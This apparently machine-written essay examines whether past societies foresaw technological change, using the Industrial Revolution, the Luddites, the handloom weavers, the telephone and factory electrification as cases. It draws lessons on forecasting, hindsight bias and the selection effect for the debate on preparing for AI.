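# Have societies seen technological upheavals coming? Historical cases and their use in the debate on preparing for AI

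## How to tell whether a society saw a change coming

Writers on technology often claim that societies sleepwalk into large technological changes. They say people adopt a new machine for its immediate use and discover only later how it has changed their work, their towns or their politics. Some writers now extend the claim to artificial intelligence. *Technological Somnambulism*, a teaching page from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, lists experts' worries about AI, from lost jobs to human extinction, and urges readers not to sleepwalk through the change.

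How a government or company should prepare for AI depends a good deal on whether earlier societies foresaw the effects of new technologies and how they responded to warnings. If nobody could have foreseen the social effects, then forecasting those of AI is probably a poor use of money, and it makes more sense to keep systems and laws easy to change. If people did foresee the effects but officials ignored their warnings, better forecasts would help little, and the task would be to get warnings heard and give somebody the authority to act on them. Earlier generations may also have warned just as loudly of harms that never came, in which case officials today have to decide how much to trust a warning.

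### Technological somnambulism

The American political theorist Langdon Winner gave the claim its best-known form in *Technologies as Forms of Life* (1983), later a chapter of his book *The Whale and the Reactor*. He uses the term "technological somnambulism" to mean that people adopt technologies without paying attention to how they remake social life. He blames habits of thought more than a lack of information.

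One such habit is to see technologies as mere tools. A person picks up a telephone, talks, and puts it down. On this view, a device affects life only while somebody is using it, and the only moral question is what the user intends to do, as with a knife that can slice bread or stab a passer-by. The separation of makers from users reinforces the habit. Engineers and repairmen deal with how things work, everyone else cares about what things are for, and neither group is responsible for asking how a device will change the pattern of life around it.

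Winner's remaining cause is that technology remakes daily life, which people mostly fail to notice because repeated activities become routine. He gives the example of a driver who sees a neighbour out walking and wants to invite him to dinner. The driver honks and shouts, but the neighbour cannot make out the words over the traffic. A car behind starts honking too, and the driver gives up and moves on. Someone could know how cars are built and what the traffic laws require without suspecting that the car would make it harder to greet a neighbour. Winner argues that people judge a new device by whether it meets a need, outperforms the old one, makes a profit or saves trouble, and notice its larger significance afterwards, as "side effects".

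Winner distinguishes this from technological determinism, the doctrine that technology drives social change while people can only look on. He thinks people had real choices and made them without noticing, so his view, unlike determinism, allows that a society could do better.

The essay's weakness is its evidence. Winner writes that anyone who predicted in the 1930s that people would watch seven hours of television a day would have been laughed at, but he gives no example of such a forecast or of anyone ridiculing one. There are records of what people in the 1930s expected of television, and of what earlier generations expected of steam or electricity, so the claim can be tested, but Winner did not test it.

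### Why effects go unforeseen and controls come late

The charge that societies fail to see change coming matters most for what economists call general-purpose technologies, a term that Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg brought into wide use in the 1990s. These technologies, such as steam power and electricity, are used across most of the economy, keep improving, and prompt further inventions. The main difficulty in forecasting their effects is predicting those inventions. To predict the social effects of electric power in its early years, a forecaster had to guess both how good generators would become and what thousands of people who had not yet entered the business would build once they had electricity.

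Uncertainty of this kind is only one reason people fail to foresee the results of their actions. In "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" (1936), the American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave five reasons why deliberate action so often has results that the actor did not expect. The first is ignorance, because people must act before they know enough, and finding out more takes time and money. The second is error, typically the assumption that what worked before will work again. The third is what he called the "imperious immediacy of interest", when someone wants the immediate result so badly that he does not consider other consequences. The fourth is basic values, which can lead people to think an action right in itself and so not ask what will follow from it. The fifth is that a prediction can defeat itself, because the people who hear it change their behaviour. Merton's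 example was Marx's forecast that workers would sink into ever deeper misery, which helped to inspire the labour movements that slowed the process down. Merton also stressed that unanticipated consequences are not necessarily bad.

Under two of these headings, interest and values, the knowledge may have been available but nobody looked for it. These cases resemble Winner's sleepwalker. Cases of ignorance do not, because the person could not have known.

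David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, was more concerned with control. Croy (1996) sets out his argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. To avoid a technology's harms, somebody must know that it does or will do harm, and it must be possible to change the technology so as to avoid that harm. Collingridge argued that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time, because a technology is easy to change only early on, before its effects are known. Writers now call this the Collingridge dilemma. His example was the car. People could easily have altered its design and use in 1908, but in his view nobody could have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol at that time.

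Controlling a technology late is hard partly because technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. People also develop an interest in keeping a technology, and *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, makes this political obstacle central to its account. Collingridge advised people to stop relying on prediction and to prefer decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to correct.

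Croy objects that keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and a developer can't decide how much to spend without some idea of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have decided how much to spend on monitoring it either. Croy argues that foresight comes in degrees. He points out that the consequences of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908, and that for most technologies, foresight falls somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late. That seems right, and it means a historian can check case by case whether the first half of the dilemma holds. If people accurately described a harm while the technology was still easy to change, Collingridge's explanation does not fit, and the failure must have had another cause.

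### The four questions

"Sleepwalking" can refer to any of these failures. Putting four separate questions to each historical case keeps them apart:

1. Did anyone foresee the device?
2. Did anyone foresee its social consequences?
3. Did people with the power to act accept the forecast?
4. Did they act in time and to effect?

A society can foresee a technology without foreseeing how people will use it. The engineers who perfected television anticipated the device for years, but according to Winner, none of them meant it to serve as a universal babysitter, which it became in many homes. Observers can therefore disagree about whether the engineers showed foresight if some are asking about the device and others about its use.

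A society can also foresee a technology's consequences and do nothing about them. Winner made this criticism of technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely social effects to inform policy. Its practitioners might correctly predict that computers would revolutionise the teaching of children, but he thought they tended to present such changes as inevitable, so that people had only to adapt. It would be a mistake to say that a society in that position lacked foresight, or to try to help it by commissioning more forecasts.

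The third question separates officials who did not believe a warning from those who believed it but could not or would not act. Disbelief may have been reasonable if the evidence was weak or the people giving the warning had been wrong before. If officials believed the warning and still did not act, there must be another explanation, such as the cost of change, the strength of the industry or the lack of any body with the legal power to step in. The fourth question covers effect as well as timing because a government may act promptly and still choose a measure that does not work.

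Large literate societies produce so many predictions that a patient historian can find one to match almost any later event. A forecast therefore deserves credit only if its author published it before the event, described the consequence specifically enough that the forecast could be proved wrong, and gave reasons that informed people of the time could weigh.

### Hindsight bias

Winner remarks that the remaking of daily life is clear to everyone in hindsight. That clarity is a source of error because of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable after it is known than it was before. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) is the classic demonstration.

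Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and listed four ways it might have ended. One group of students read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had really happened. Each group was given a different outcome, so the sentence was false for three of them. All the students then used the passage to estimate how probable each outcome had been.

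| Outcome | Average estimate, ending not given | Average estimate, told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff found the largest rise, 23.4 points, for a British victory. Across six runs of the experiment, with four different events, the estimate rose in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 points.

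Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. One fact in the passage was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.28 among students given no ending and 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. A historian who knows that a technology later did harm, and searches the archives for early warnings about it, is in the same position as the students who believed the British had won. An uneasy letter looks decisive to the historian, though its first readers had no special reason to notice it.

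Trying to correct for this does not help much. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the outcome. In 13 of 16 cases, they still gave the reported outcome a higher probability than students who did not know it. The average gap was 9.2 points, only slightly smaller than in the first experiment. Students who tried to guess the answers of other, uninformed students did about as badly. This last result weakens the sleepwalking claim, because anyone who says that an earlier generation should have known is making the same kind of guess.

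Researchers disagree about how general hindsight bias is. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found the bias again. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists that success and two failures. In one of the failures, Seda and colleagues (2025) found no difference between foresight and hindsight among 431 people in Brazil. The blogger Mark Rubin quotes a 2026 paper by Blank and colleagues, who got a negative result in their own experiment on a related question and concluded that the generality of the bias had been overestimated. So it would be wrong to subtract ten points from every judgement about the past. An easy precaution against the bias, and good practice anyway, is to judge what people foresaw by what they wrote before the outcome, including what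 they wrote about outcomes that did not happen.

### The selection effect

A historian who reads only contemporary documents can still go wrong in choosing which technologies to study. Choosing cases because they turned out badly or are well remembered creates a distortion called the selection effect. Researchers have measured the accuracy of real forecasts, but an invented example is enough to show how large the distortion can be.

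Suppose a country has adopted 100 technologies, and 20 of them did serious harm. Credible people had warned of serious harm from 15 of those 20 and from 40 of the other 80.

| Invented example | Did serious harm | Did no serious harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible warning | 15 | 40 | 55 |
| No credible warning | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

A historian who studies only the 20 harmful technologies finds that experts had warned about 15 of them, or 75%, and may well conclude that the country ignored ample warning. An official living through these events does not know which technologies will prove harmful. She has one of 55 warnings, only 15 of which are right, so the chance that hers is right is 27%. Both percentages are correct, but the historian's is the share of harms that experts predicted, and the official needs to know the share of warnings that prove right. A third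 writer, who wants to show that the country did not see the harms coming, can write about only the five that no one credible predicted.

The official should still not ignore the warning. Of the 45 technologies that drew no credible warning, five (11%) did harm, so harm is about two and a half times as likely when there is a credible warning, even though most warnings are wrong. If a precaution would certainly prevent the harm, a 27% chance of harm is ample reason to spend a tenth of what the harm would cost, but on these figures alone it does not justify spending half.

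Some of the 40 warnings that were not followed by serious harm may have been false alarms, meaning the harm would not have happened even without precautions. Others may have been correct warnings that people acted on. If precautions prevented the harm in 10 of the 40 cases, then 25 of the 55 warnings were right, or 45%, and the official has a much stronger reason to listen. Counting warnings and harms cannot separate the two groups, so a historian has to work out, for each technology, what would have happened if nobody had taken precautions.

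## Steam power and the factory, 1780 to 1850

Britain mechanised cotton before any other large industry. Early in the eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of raw cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of labour. By about 1795, it took 300 hours with power-assisted machines. Cotton made up about 1% of the British economy in the early 1780s and 7 or 8% thirty years later, according to Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), a study of machinery and wages in these decades.

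### What people expected of the machines

Workers rioted against spinning machines in 1779 and then largely stopped, because cheap yarn created so much work for weavers that people who lost spinning jobs could find work at the loom. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, thought that many economists of the day concluded from this early experience that machinery would be equally painless everywhere. This is Merton's second reason for unexpected results, the assumption that what worked before will work again.

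Some people in the trade doubted that a machine could weave at all. Edmund Cartwright, the clergyman who patented a power loom in 1785, recalled suggesting the idea to some Manchester men the year before and hearing them agree that it was impracticable. This is weak evidence, because the story reached print decades later and flatters Cartwright. But in his account, the same men already expected that the mills would soon spin more yarn than anyone could weave, the problem his loom would solve.

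Economists had a gloomy theory of where growth would lead. The economic historian Robert Allen notes in *Engels' pause* (2009) that Malthus, Ricardo and later Marx all expected real wages, meaning what a wage will buy, to stay about the same. Malthus and Ricardo thought that better pay would make the population grow until competition for work pushed wages back to subsistence. Ricardo also held that feeding more people meant farming poorer land, so food would cost more, profits would shrink and investment would eventually stop.

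They were wrong about the century ahead. On Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 90% between 1840 and 1900, and the real wage by 123%. The old limits on wages had begun to weaken even earlier. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) estimates that population growth as fast as Britain's between 1770 and 1820 would in earlier times have cut real wages by about a quarter; instead, they rose by about 12%.

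Economists of the time had little reason to expect a century of sustained growth. Crafts finds that output per worker rose by only 16% in the fifty years to 1820, or 0.3% a year, and he dates the steam age to after 1830.

### Ricardo on machinery

David Ricardo, the leading economist of his day, at first shared the optimistic view of machines. If a new machine let stocking-makers produce four times as much with the same labour, and people wanted only twice as many stockings, some workers would lose their jobs. But the capital that had paid them would still exist, and Ricardo assumed that its owner would use it to hire people to make something else. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour. Two years later he retracted this view in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of his main book.

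In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, Ricardo imagines a capitalist with £20,000 who produces food and other necessaries. He has £7,000 in buildings and tools and uses the remaining £13,000 to pay wages. His profit is 10%. One year he sets half his men to building a machine.

| | Ordinary year | Year the machine is built | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
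| Food and necessaries produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Machine produced | none | £7,500 | none |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

In the middle year, the men produce £15,000 of value as usual, but half of it is a machine and only the other half is necessaries that can support workers. The capitalist takes his £2,000 profit from the £7,500 of necessaries, which leaves £5,500 for next year's wages, 58% less than before. His total capital is still £20,000. From then on, the machine and a smaller workforce produce £7,500 a year, enough to replace the £5,500 and yield the same £2,000 profit. If the machine makes goods cheaper, that profit buys more than before.

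Ricardo wrote that he had wrongly assumed that a country's gross income must grow whenever its net income (profits and rents) grew. Workers depend on gross income, which falls by half in his example.

The result depends on the capitalist paying for the machine out of the wage fund, all at once. Ricardo admitted that inventions come gradually and that owners mostly pay for machines out of new savings, in which case the demand for labour grows more slowly but need not fall. He also expected cheaper goods to make saving easier, and the extra capital to re-employ people in time. So the chapter proves only that machinery can hurt workers as a class. Workers believed that it frequently did, and Ricardo still concluded that their belief was "not founded on prejudice and error". But he opposed any check on machines, because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody in Britain.

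Why Ricardo changed his mind is uncertain. John Barton had put a similar argument to him in 1817, and Ricardo had rejected it. Acemoglu and Johnson think events are the likelier cause. Ricardo entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on a committee on poor relief when the weavers' anger over falling wages was at its height. That August, troops broke up a huge demonstration for political reform in Manchester, in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. Acemoglu and Johnson concede that nobody has found the moment he changed his mind. Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026), a short summary of their research, is less careful and says he did so after witnessing the weavers' collapse firsthand. Ricardo's chapter never mentions weavers, and several later economists, including Hayek and Schumpeter, noticed that its reasoning is close to Barton's. A slow conversion to Barton's argument,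 helped along by events, fits the evidence about as well.

### The Luddites

Many workers had reached the same conclusion ten years earlier. The men who began breaking machines in Nottinghamshire in 1811, in the name of a mythical leader called Ned Ludd, made stockings on knitting frames, a type of machine already two centuries old. They objected that some employers were using the frames to make cheap stockings cut from wide pieces of cloth, hiring people who had served no apprenticeship, and paying below the customary rates. They wanted the old rules of the trade restored. In Yorkshire, the croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand, did oppose a machine itself. They had first asked Parliament to enforce old laws that protected their craft, but Parliament repealed those laws in 1809. In Lancashire, crowds attacked mills that used power looms.

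The government sent thousands of soldiers to the affected counties, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men. The stocking-makers also sought a bill to regulate their trade, which passed the Commons in 1812 but failed in the Lords. Over the next two years, Parliament repealed the Elizabethan laws that let magistrates fix wages and workers insist on apprenticeship.

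The croppers expected machines to replace their craft, and this happened within a generation. "Luddite" now means someone with an irrational fear of machines, which is unfair to people who accurately described the threat to their trades.

### The handloom weavers

The handloom weavers were a far larger group, and their decline took decades. The spinning machines had made them prosperous. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, argues that their high wages helped to ruin them by making it profitable to develop even a crude labour-saving machine. Power looms wove about 5% of Britain's cotton cloth around 1815 and 95% by about 1845.

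In the wage series that Acemoglu and Johnson use, a handloom weaver's weekly pay fell from 240 old pence (20 shillings) in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. Cotton factory workers earned about 120 pence in both 1806 and 1820. Yet the number of handloom weavers rose from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820 and was still about that high in the early 1830s. Some weavers disliked factory discipline, but there was little factory work for them anyway. Power-loom weaving employed only about 11,000 people in 1820.

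The power loom probably doesn't explain the whole collapse in weavers' wages. Britain had 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. Even if each did the work of three handlooms, a generous guess for 1820, hand weavers still made about 85% of the cloth that year, when their wages had already fallen by more than half. Too many people had entered a trade that was easy to learn, and it seems likely that this caused much of the early fall and that the power loom then made recovery impossible. The date of the fall is also open to dispute, since Allen, who calculates weavers' incomes from the prices of cloth and yarn, finds that they earned well until after the Napoleonic Wars.

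The weavers petitioned Parliament for most of this period. In 1808 many small manufacturers joined them in asking for a legal minimum wage, according to testimony in an older history, *The Industrial Revolution*. In 1811 a Commons committee considered petitions from Manchester, Bolton and Paisley. It answered, in a report printed in the parliamentary record, Hansard, as *On Petition of Several Weavers*, that Parliament could not interfere with the freedom of trade. By 1827 officials understood what was happening. That year the Select Committee on Emigration from the United Kingdom described a "gradual but certain" shift from the handloom to the power loom and its effects on the manufacturing districts.

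Hansard records that the petitioners from Bolton in 1834 included 10,000 residents, the town's magistrates and clergy, and 45 manufacturers. The Commons appointed committees of inquiry in 1834 and 1835. The second recommended a form of minimum wage, and that year John Maxwell, a Scottish member, asked permission to introduce a bill. He cited a weaver who had earned 26 or 27 shillings a week in 1797 and now earned five and a half shillings for longer hours.

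In the debate recorded in Hansard's *Hand-loom weavers*, nobody denied the weavers' distress. Charles Poulett Thomson, the trade minister, pointed out that the committee had blamed machinery, war taxes, currency changes, yarn exports and cut-throat competition, and asked how a minimum wage could cure any of them. Joseph Hume said that the law might force an employer to pay a shilling more but could not force the public to buy the more expensive cloth. Others told the weavers to find different work. Maxwell asked where, since farming already had too many workers and the other trades were turning newcomers away. The House refused him permission by 129 votes to 41.

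Hume was probably right that a minimum wage, by raising the price of handwoven cloth, would have sent orders to the mills sooner. But Parliament could have helped the weavers without raising the price of cloth. William Gillon reminded the House that it had just voted £20 million to compensate West Indian slave owners, and offered to second a grant of the same size to the weavers. One speaker counted 800,000 people living by the trade, so the grant would have come to £25 each, or about 21 months of a weaver's pay. No minister took up the idea.

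In July 1837 Maxwell asked for a royal commission, and Poulett Thomson opposed even that. Hansard reports him saying that the committees had already filled two large volumes with evidence and that a commission could learn nothing more. Maxwell seems to have lost by 53 votes to 45, but the government soon gave way, and a commission sat until 1841. *The Industrial Revolution* quotes, with evident agreement, one member's remark that the weavers' best friends were those who would help them into other work. By then many young weavers were leaving the trade anyway, and it was increasingly the older ones who remained.

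### Engels' pause

It is harder to say whether workers as a whole shared the weavers' misfortune. Allen called the early nineteenth century, when output per worker grew but wages hardly did, "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who had described the pattern in 1845. He compared a 46% rise in output per worker between 1780 and 1840 with a rise of only 12% in Charles Feinstein's index of real wages. He argues that the profits paid for the investment that eventually raised wages.

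Crafts recalculated the output figure using Allen's method and got 39%. He also lists higher wage estimates by Gregory Clark and by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf.

| Rise from 1780 to 1840 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, Crafts's correction | 39% |
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's pay data with Allen's price index | 18% |
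| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5% |

If Clark is right, there was no pause. Allen finds Clark's series unconvincing, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the higher estimates. Crafts disagrees with Allen mainly about who received the gains. Allen has labour's share of national income falling from 56% in 1800 to 44% in 1860, while Crafts has it rising slightly, to 60%. The gap comes largely from the choice of prices. Allen had to measure wages against the cost of living, while Crafts measured them against the price of everything Britain produced, including cotton goods that were rapidly getting cheaper. Crafts's measure is the right one for dividing up national income, though Allen's would have mattered more to a family buying bread.

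Acemoglu and Johnson use the weavers to argue that automation raises wages only if it creates new kinds of work or enough hiring in related trades, and only if workers have the power to claim a share of the gains. They find little such new work before the railways of the 1830s. Workers also had little power, since fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832 and unions were illegal until 1824. The argument is persuasive for the weavers, but whether it holds for the whole economy depends partly on how the dispute between Allen and Crafts is resolved.

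### The Factory Acts

Parliament did act on a different consequence of the factory, the long hours that children worked in it.

| Act | Who it covered | Main rules | Who enforced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1802 | Pauper apprentices, mainly in cotton and wool mills | 12-hour day, no night work, some schooling | Visitors chosen by local magistrates |
| 1819 | Children in cotton mills | None under 9; 12-hour day up to age 16 | Local magistrates |
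| 1833 | Children and teenagers in most textile mills | None under 9 (except in silk); 48-hour week under 13; 12-hour day under 18; schooling for the youngest | Four government inspectors |
| 1844 | Women as well | 12-hour day for women; half days for children, now from age 8; guards on machinery | Inspectors |
| 1847 | Women and teenagers | 10-hour day | Inspectors |

The first two acts had little effect. Magistrates were often mill owners or their friends, and a worker who complained could lose his job. The four inspectors appointed in 1833 answered to the Home Secretary in London. They could enter a mill while it was running, demand to see its records and prosecute its owner. They could not watch thousands of mills, and until 1837 there was no general register of births to prove a child's age. But the inspectors published regular reports on how owners evaded the law, and the 1844 act closed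 several of the gaps they had described. This system of inspection and reporting fits Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions whose mistakes show up quickly. Historians still disagree about how much of the later fall in child labour came from the law and how much from better machines.

Children got this protection and weavers did not, partly because the House would not limit the hours of people it considered capable of deciding for themselves, and it counted weavers among them. In an 1836 debate recorded in Hansard, a speaker recalled that the House had rejected such limits and had then protected children instead.

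Employers and some economists also gave warnings. In 1837 Nassau Senior argued that a typical cotton mill earned its entire net profit in the last hour of the day, so a ten-hour law would ruin the industry. His warning proved wrong. Parliament passed the law in 1847, and the cotton industry kept growing.

### The four questions answered

By the 1780s people could see machines spinning yarn, and some expected a shortage of weavers, but there is little evidence that anyone predicted a successful power loom.

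Contemporaries were better at predicting the social consequences. Barton, the croppers and eventually Ricardo explained in advance how machines could impoverish workers, and gave reasons that others could check. But they were describing particular trades or the near future, and the most famous economists of the time did not foresee the long rise in living standards that followed.

Ministers in 1835 agreed that the weavers were in distress, and another opponent of the wage bill told the House that the power loom would go on taking their work. More forecasting would have changed little, because ministers believed that fixing wages would make things worse, and the weavers had few votes with which to press for anything else.

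Parliament's response was mixed. It limited children's working hours in 1802 but did not appoint inspectors who could enforce the limits until 1833. It held inquiries into the plight of the handloom weavers until most of their trade had disappeared.

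## The telephone and electricity, 1876 to 1930

The telephone is a good test of foresight because so many people wrote down what they expected of it. In the 1970s Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a group that collected these predictions and compared them with what happened, a method researchers call retrospective technology assessment. He published the results in a volume of essays for the telephone's centenary and then in a book, *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983). Pool's study covers one technology in depth, while later studies have scored forecasts across many.

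### Pool's study of telephone forecasts

Pool's group read what inventors, telephone executives, journalists, historians and sociologists wrote about the telephone's social effects between 1876 and the Second World War. They compared the predictions with later events and asked who had made them and by what method. Elon University's online history of the telephone lists many of the expectations the book records. People thought the telephone would strengthen democracy, let workers move out of the cities, take business from the post office, ease loneliness and ruin the art of writing. Some thought it would help the police, and others thought it would help criminals.

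The table sets some well-known forecasts of the period beside what happened.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander Graham Bell, 1878 | Wires will join homes, shops and factories through a central office, and later join cities | Correct |
| Kate Field, journalist, 1878 | People talking hundreds of miles apart will see each other | Correct, but video calls took more than a century to become common |
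| William Preece, British Post Office, 1878 | Britain needs telephones less than America does because it has plenty of messengers | Wrong in the long run |
| John J. Carty, telephone engineer, 1891 | Telephones will work without wires | Correct |
| Carty, on another occasion | A world telephone system will require a common language and bring peace | The system came, but the common language and the peace did not |
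| Journalists and reformers | The telephone will defeat crime | Wrong |

In a letter from London to a group of investors, Bell forecast a telephone network like the gas and water pipes that already ran under large cities, with branches into each building. The forecast was bold, although the first commercial exchange had opened in New Haven, Connecticut, two months earlier. Americans still had only about 49,000 telephones in 1880. By 1910 the Bell system had 5.8 million, and a text from the 1920s, reprinted in NCpedia's *Primary Source*, gives a figure of more than 17 million, or one for every seven people. Bell did not anticipate in his letter that growth would be uneven. A million fewer American farms had a telephone in 1940 than in 1920.

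The forecasts about crime did not come from the people building the telephone system or from experts on policing. They were somewhat reasonable, because a householder with a telephone could call the police immediately. But criminals could use telephones too. In the 1920s Roy Olmstead ran a large bootlegging business in Seattle by telephone, and federal agents caught him by tapping the lines.

Many people also expected the telephone to be a broadcasting service. Bell encouraged the idea himself. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* recounts how he impressed the judges at the Philadelphia exhibition of 1876 by reciting Hamlet's soliloquy down the wire. In 1893 Theodore Puskas started a telephone newspaper in Hungary. His subscribers, eventually more than 6,000, could pick up the receiver and hear news, stock prices and reports from parliament, with concerts and plays in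 the evening. Radio later provided the same kind of service without wires. The people who predicted telephone broadcasting were wrong about the device but right that families would want news and music at home, so it seems harsh to count their predictions simply as failures.

Pool concluded that the best forecasts came from people like Bell and his business partners, who understood the equipment and had to work out what it would cost and who would pay. Journalists and reformers tended to start with a social problem and imagine the telephone solving it. Pool was troubled to find so few serious forecasts or analyses by historians and social scientists.

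This finding probably overstates the insiders' foresight. They had the money and the patents to make their own forecasts come true. Entrepreneurs who guessed wrong mostly went out of business, and fewer of their letters survive, so the selection effect applies here too. Insiders also made worse predictions about matters further from their work, as Carty's hopes for world peace show. The sociologist Claude Fischer, in *America Calling* (1992), found that telephone companies were slow to realize how much their customers wanted to chat. The first telephone advertisement, in 1877, quoted a rate for "social purposes", but for decades the companies sold the telephone mainly as a tool for business and household errands, and some managers tried to discourage idle talk.

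Even knowing the outcome, Pool found it hard to tell which effects the telephone had caused. "Post-diction is almost as hard as prediction", he wrote, in a passage that American Heritage quotes. For example, the telephone both drew people into city centres and helped them leave. Carty argued that skyscrapers depended on it, because a tall building full of messengers would need so many lifts that little room would remain for offices. But it also let firms and families move to the suburbs and stay in touch. Trams, cars and electric lifts were also moving people in both directions in those decades. Nobody can rerun the period without telephones, so a verdict on a forecast such as "the telephone will empty the cities" depends partly on the judge's view of what else was changing cities.

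### Western Union and Bell's patents

Popular histories often cite the same example of failure to foresee the telephone. In the usual version, which American Heritage tells as fact, Bell and his partners offered all their patents to the Western Union Telegraph Company for $100,000 in late 1876. Its president, William Orton, is supposed to have asked what use the company could make of "an electrical toy".

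A committee report dated November 1876, which calls the plan to put telephones in homes and businesses idiotic, is the most quotable piece of evidence, but it is almost certainly a fabrication. Wolff (1976), in *The marriage that almost was*, points out that it is addressed to Chauncey Depew as president of Western Union, a post he never held. The blog post Wondermark's *True Stuff* traces the report's first known printing to a 1968 engineering journal. The man who published it there had combined two versions, one of which was widely known among engineers in the Boston area.

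The only evidence Wolff knew of for the offer was a 1913 recollection by Thomas Watson, Bell's assistant. There probably were negotiations, though. Hochfelder (2002), in *Constructing an Industrial Divide*, cites letters by Gardiner Hubbard, Bell's father-in-law and main backer, which suggest that Hubbard and Western Union negotiated for about a year from October 1876. The letterbooks of Western Union's presidents contain no mention of such talks before February 1878. Watson's recollection is therefore still the only source for the price of $100,000, and nobody has found a contemporary record of why Orton refused.

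Whatever his reasons, the refusal does not prove that Orton failed to see the telephone's potential. In 1875 he had engaged Thomas Edison to work on the same problems as Bell. According to Depew, who told the story half a century later, Orton called Bell's invention a toy but added that if it had any merit, Western Union would use the rival patents of the inventor Elisha Gray to take the business away from Bell. The company soon tried to do so by selling a telephone service that used designs by Gray, Edison and Amos Dolbear, and Bell's company sued. The two sides settled in November 1879. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Patent Scope, Not Invention, Decided the American Telephone Market*, Western Union left the telephone business and handed over its exchanges in 55 cities in return for 20% of Bell's telephone rental income for 17 years.

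A refusal in 1876 would also have been reasonable on the evidence then available. Western Union carried nearly 20 million messages that year, many of them over long distances. Bell's first advertisement offered telephones for use no more than twenty miles apart and warned that the words would at first seem indistinct. Hochfelder notes that Hubbard admitted in January 1878 that he doubted a valuable instrument could be made under the 1876 patents. The valuable features were in the patents of 1877. If Orton made a mistake, it was mostly about patents, so the story is weak evidence of how well he could foresee the telephone's success.

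Gray is a better example of someone who foresaw the device but missed its importance. Hounshell (1980) reports in *Two Paths to the Telephone* that the US Patent Office received Bell's application on 14 February 1876 and Gray's description of a similar device a few hours later. Bell was a 28-year-old amateur, while Gray was 40 and had held electrical patents for almost a decade. Yet Gray had told his attorney in 1875 that the talking telegraph, though scientifically interesting, had "no commercial value at present".

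### The electric motor

The history of electricity bears on how long a society has between the first working version of a technology and its main effects. The economic historian Paul David (1990) examined this gap in American factories. He was addressing economists who wondered why computers had done so little for productivity, and he suggested that the dynamo, which generates electric current, had once been just as disappointing.

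In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts connected the shaft to the machines below. The whole shaft turned whenever the engine ran, even if only a few machines were in use. Owners placed machines close to the shaft, arranged by how much power they needed, and spread the work over several floors to keep the shafts short.

Companies in New York and London opened central power stations in the early 1880s, mostly to sell lighting. The factory then changed in three steps:

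1. Some owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This could save fuel, but the work went on as before.
2. Others divided the machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a shorter shaft. Managers could now shut down one group without stopping the rest.
3. Eventually engineers put a separate motor on each machine, which did away with the overhead shafts. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the work, and use the space overhead for cranes and better lighting.

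Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, also covers the shift from steam to electric power in factories, between 1880 and 1930. He found that electric drive reduced the energy needed to run machinery, but mattered more because it let factories produce more from the same labour and capital. Owners who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old shafts got little of that second benefit.

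Electricity spread slowly. In 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and even in towns and cities only 8% did. Electric motors provided less than 5% of the power driving factory machinery. David found that their share took roughly two more decades to reach half, and Devine puts it at about 78% in 1929.

David blamed the delay largely on the old factories, which still worked. It was seldom profitable to tear down a sound building for a better layout, so growing industries that needed new plants anyway benefited first. Utilities did not supply cheap electricity until around the First World War. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design the new kind of factory, with few existing examples to study at first.

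Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, about forty years after the first central stations. David estimated that growth in electric motor capacity could account statistically for about half of the acceleration. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, also credit the electrified factory, but give weight to the labour market too. Immigration fell during and after the First World War, wages rose, and employers had more reason to rebuild their plants around machines.

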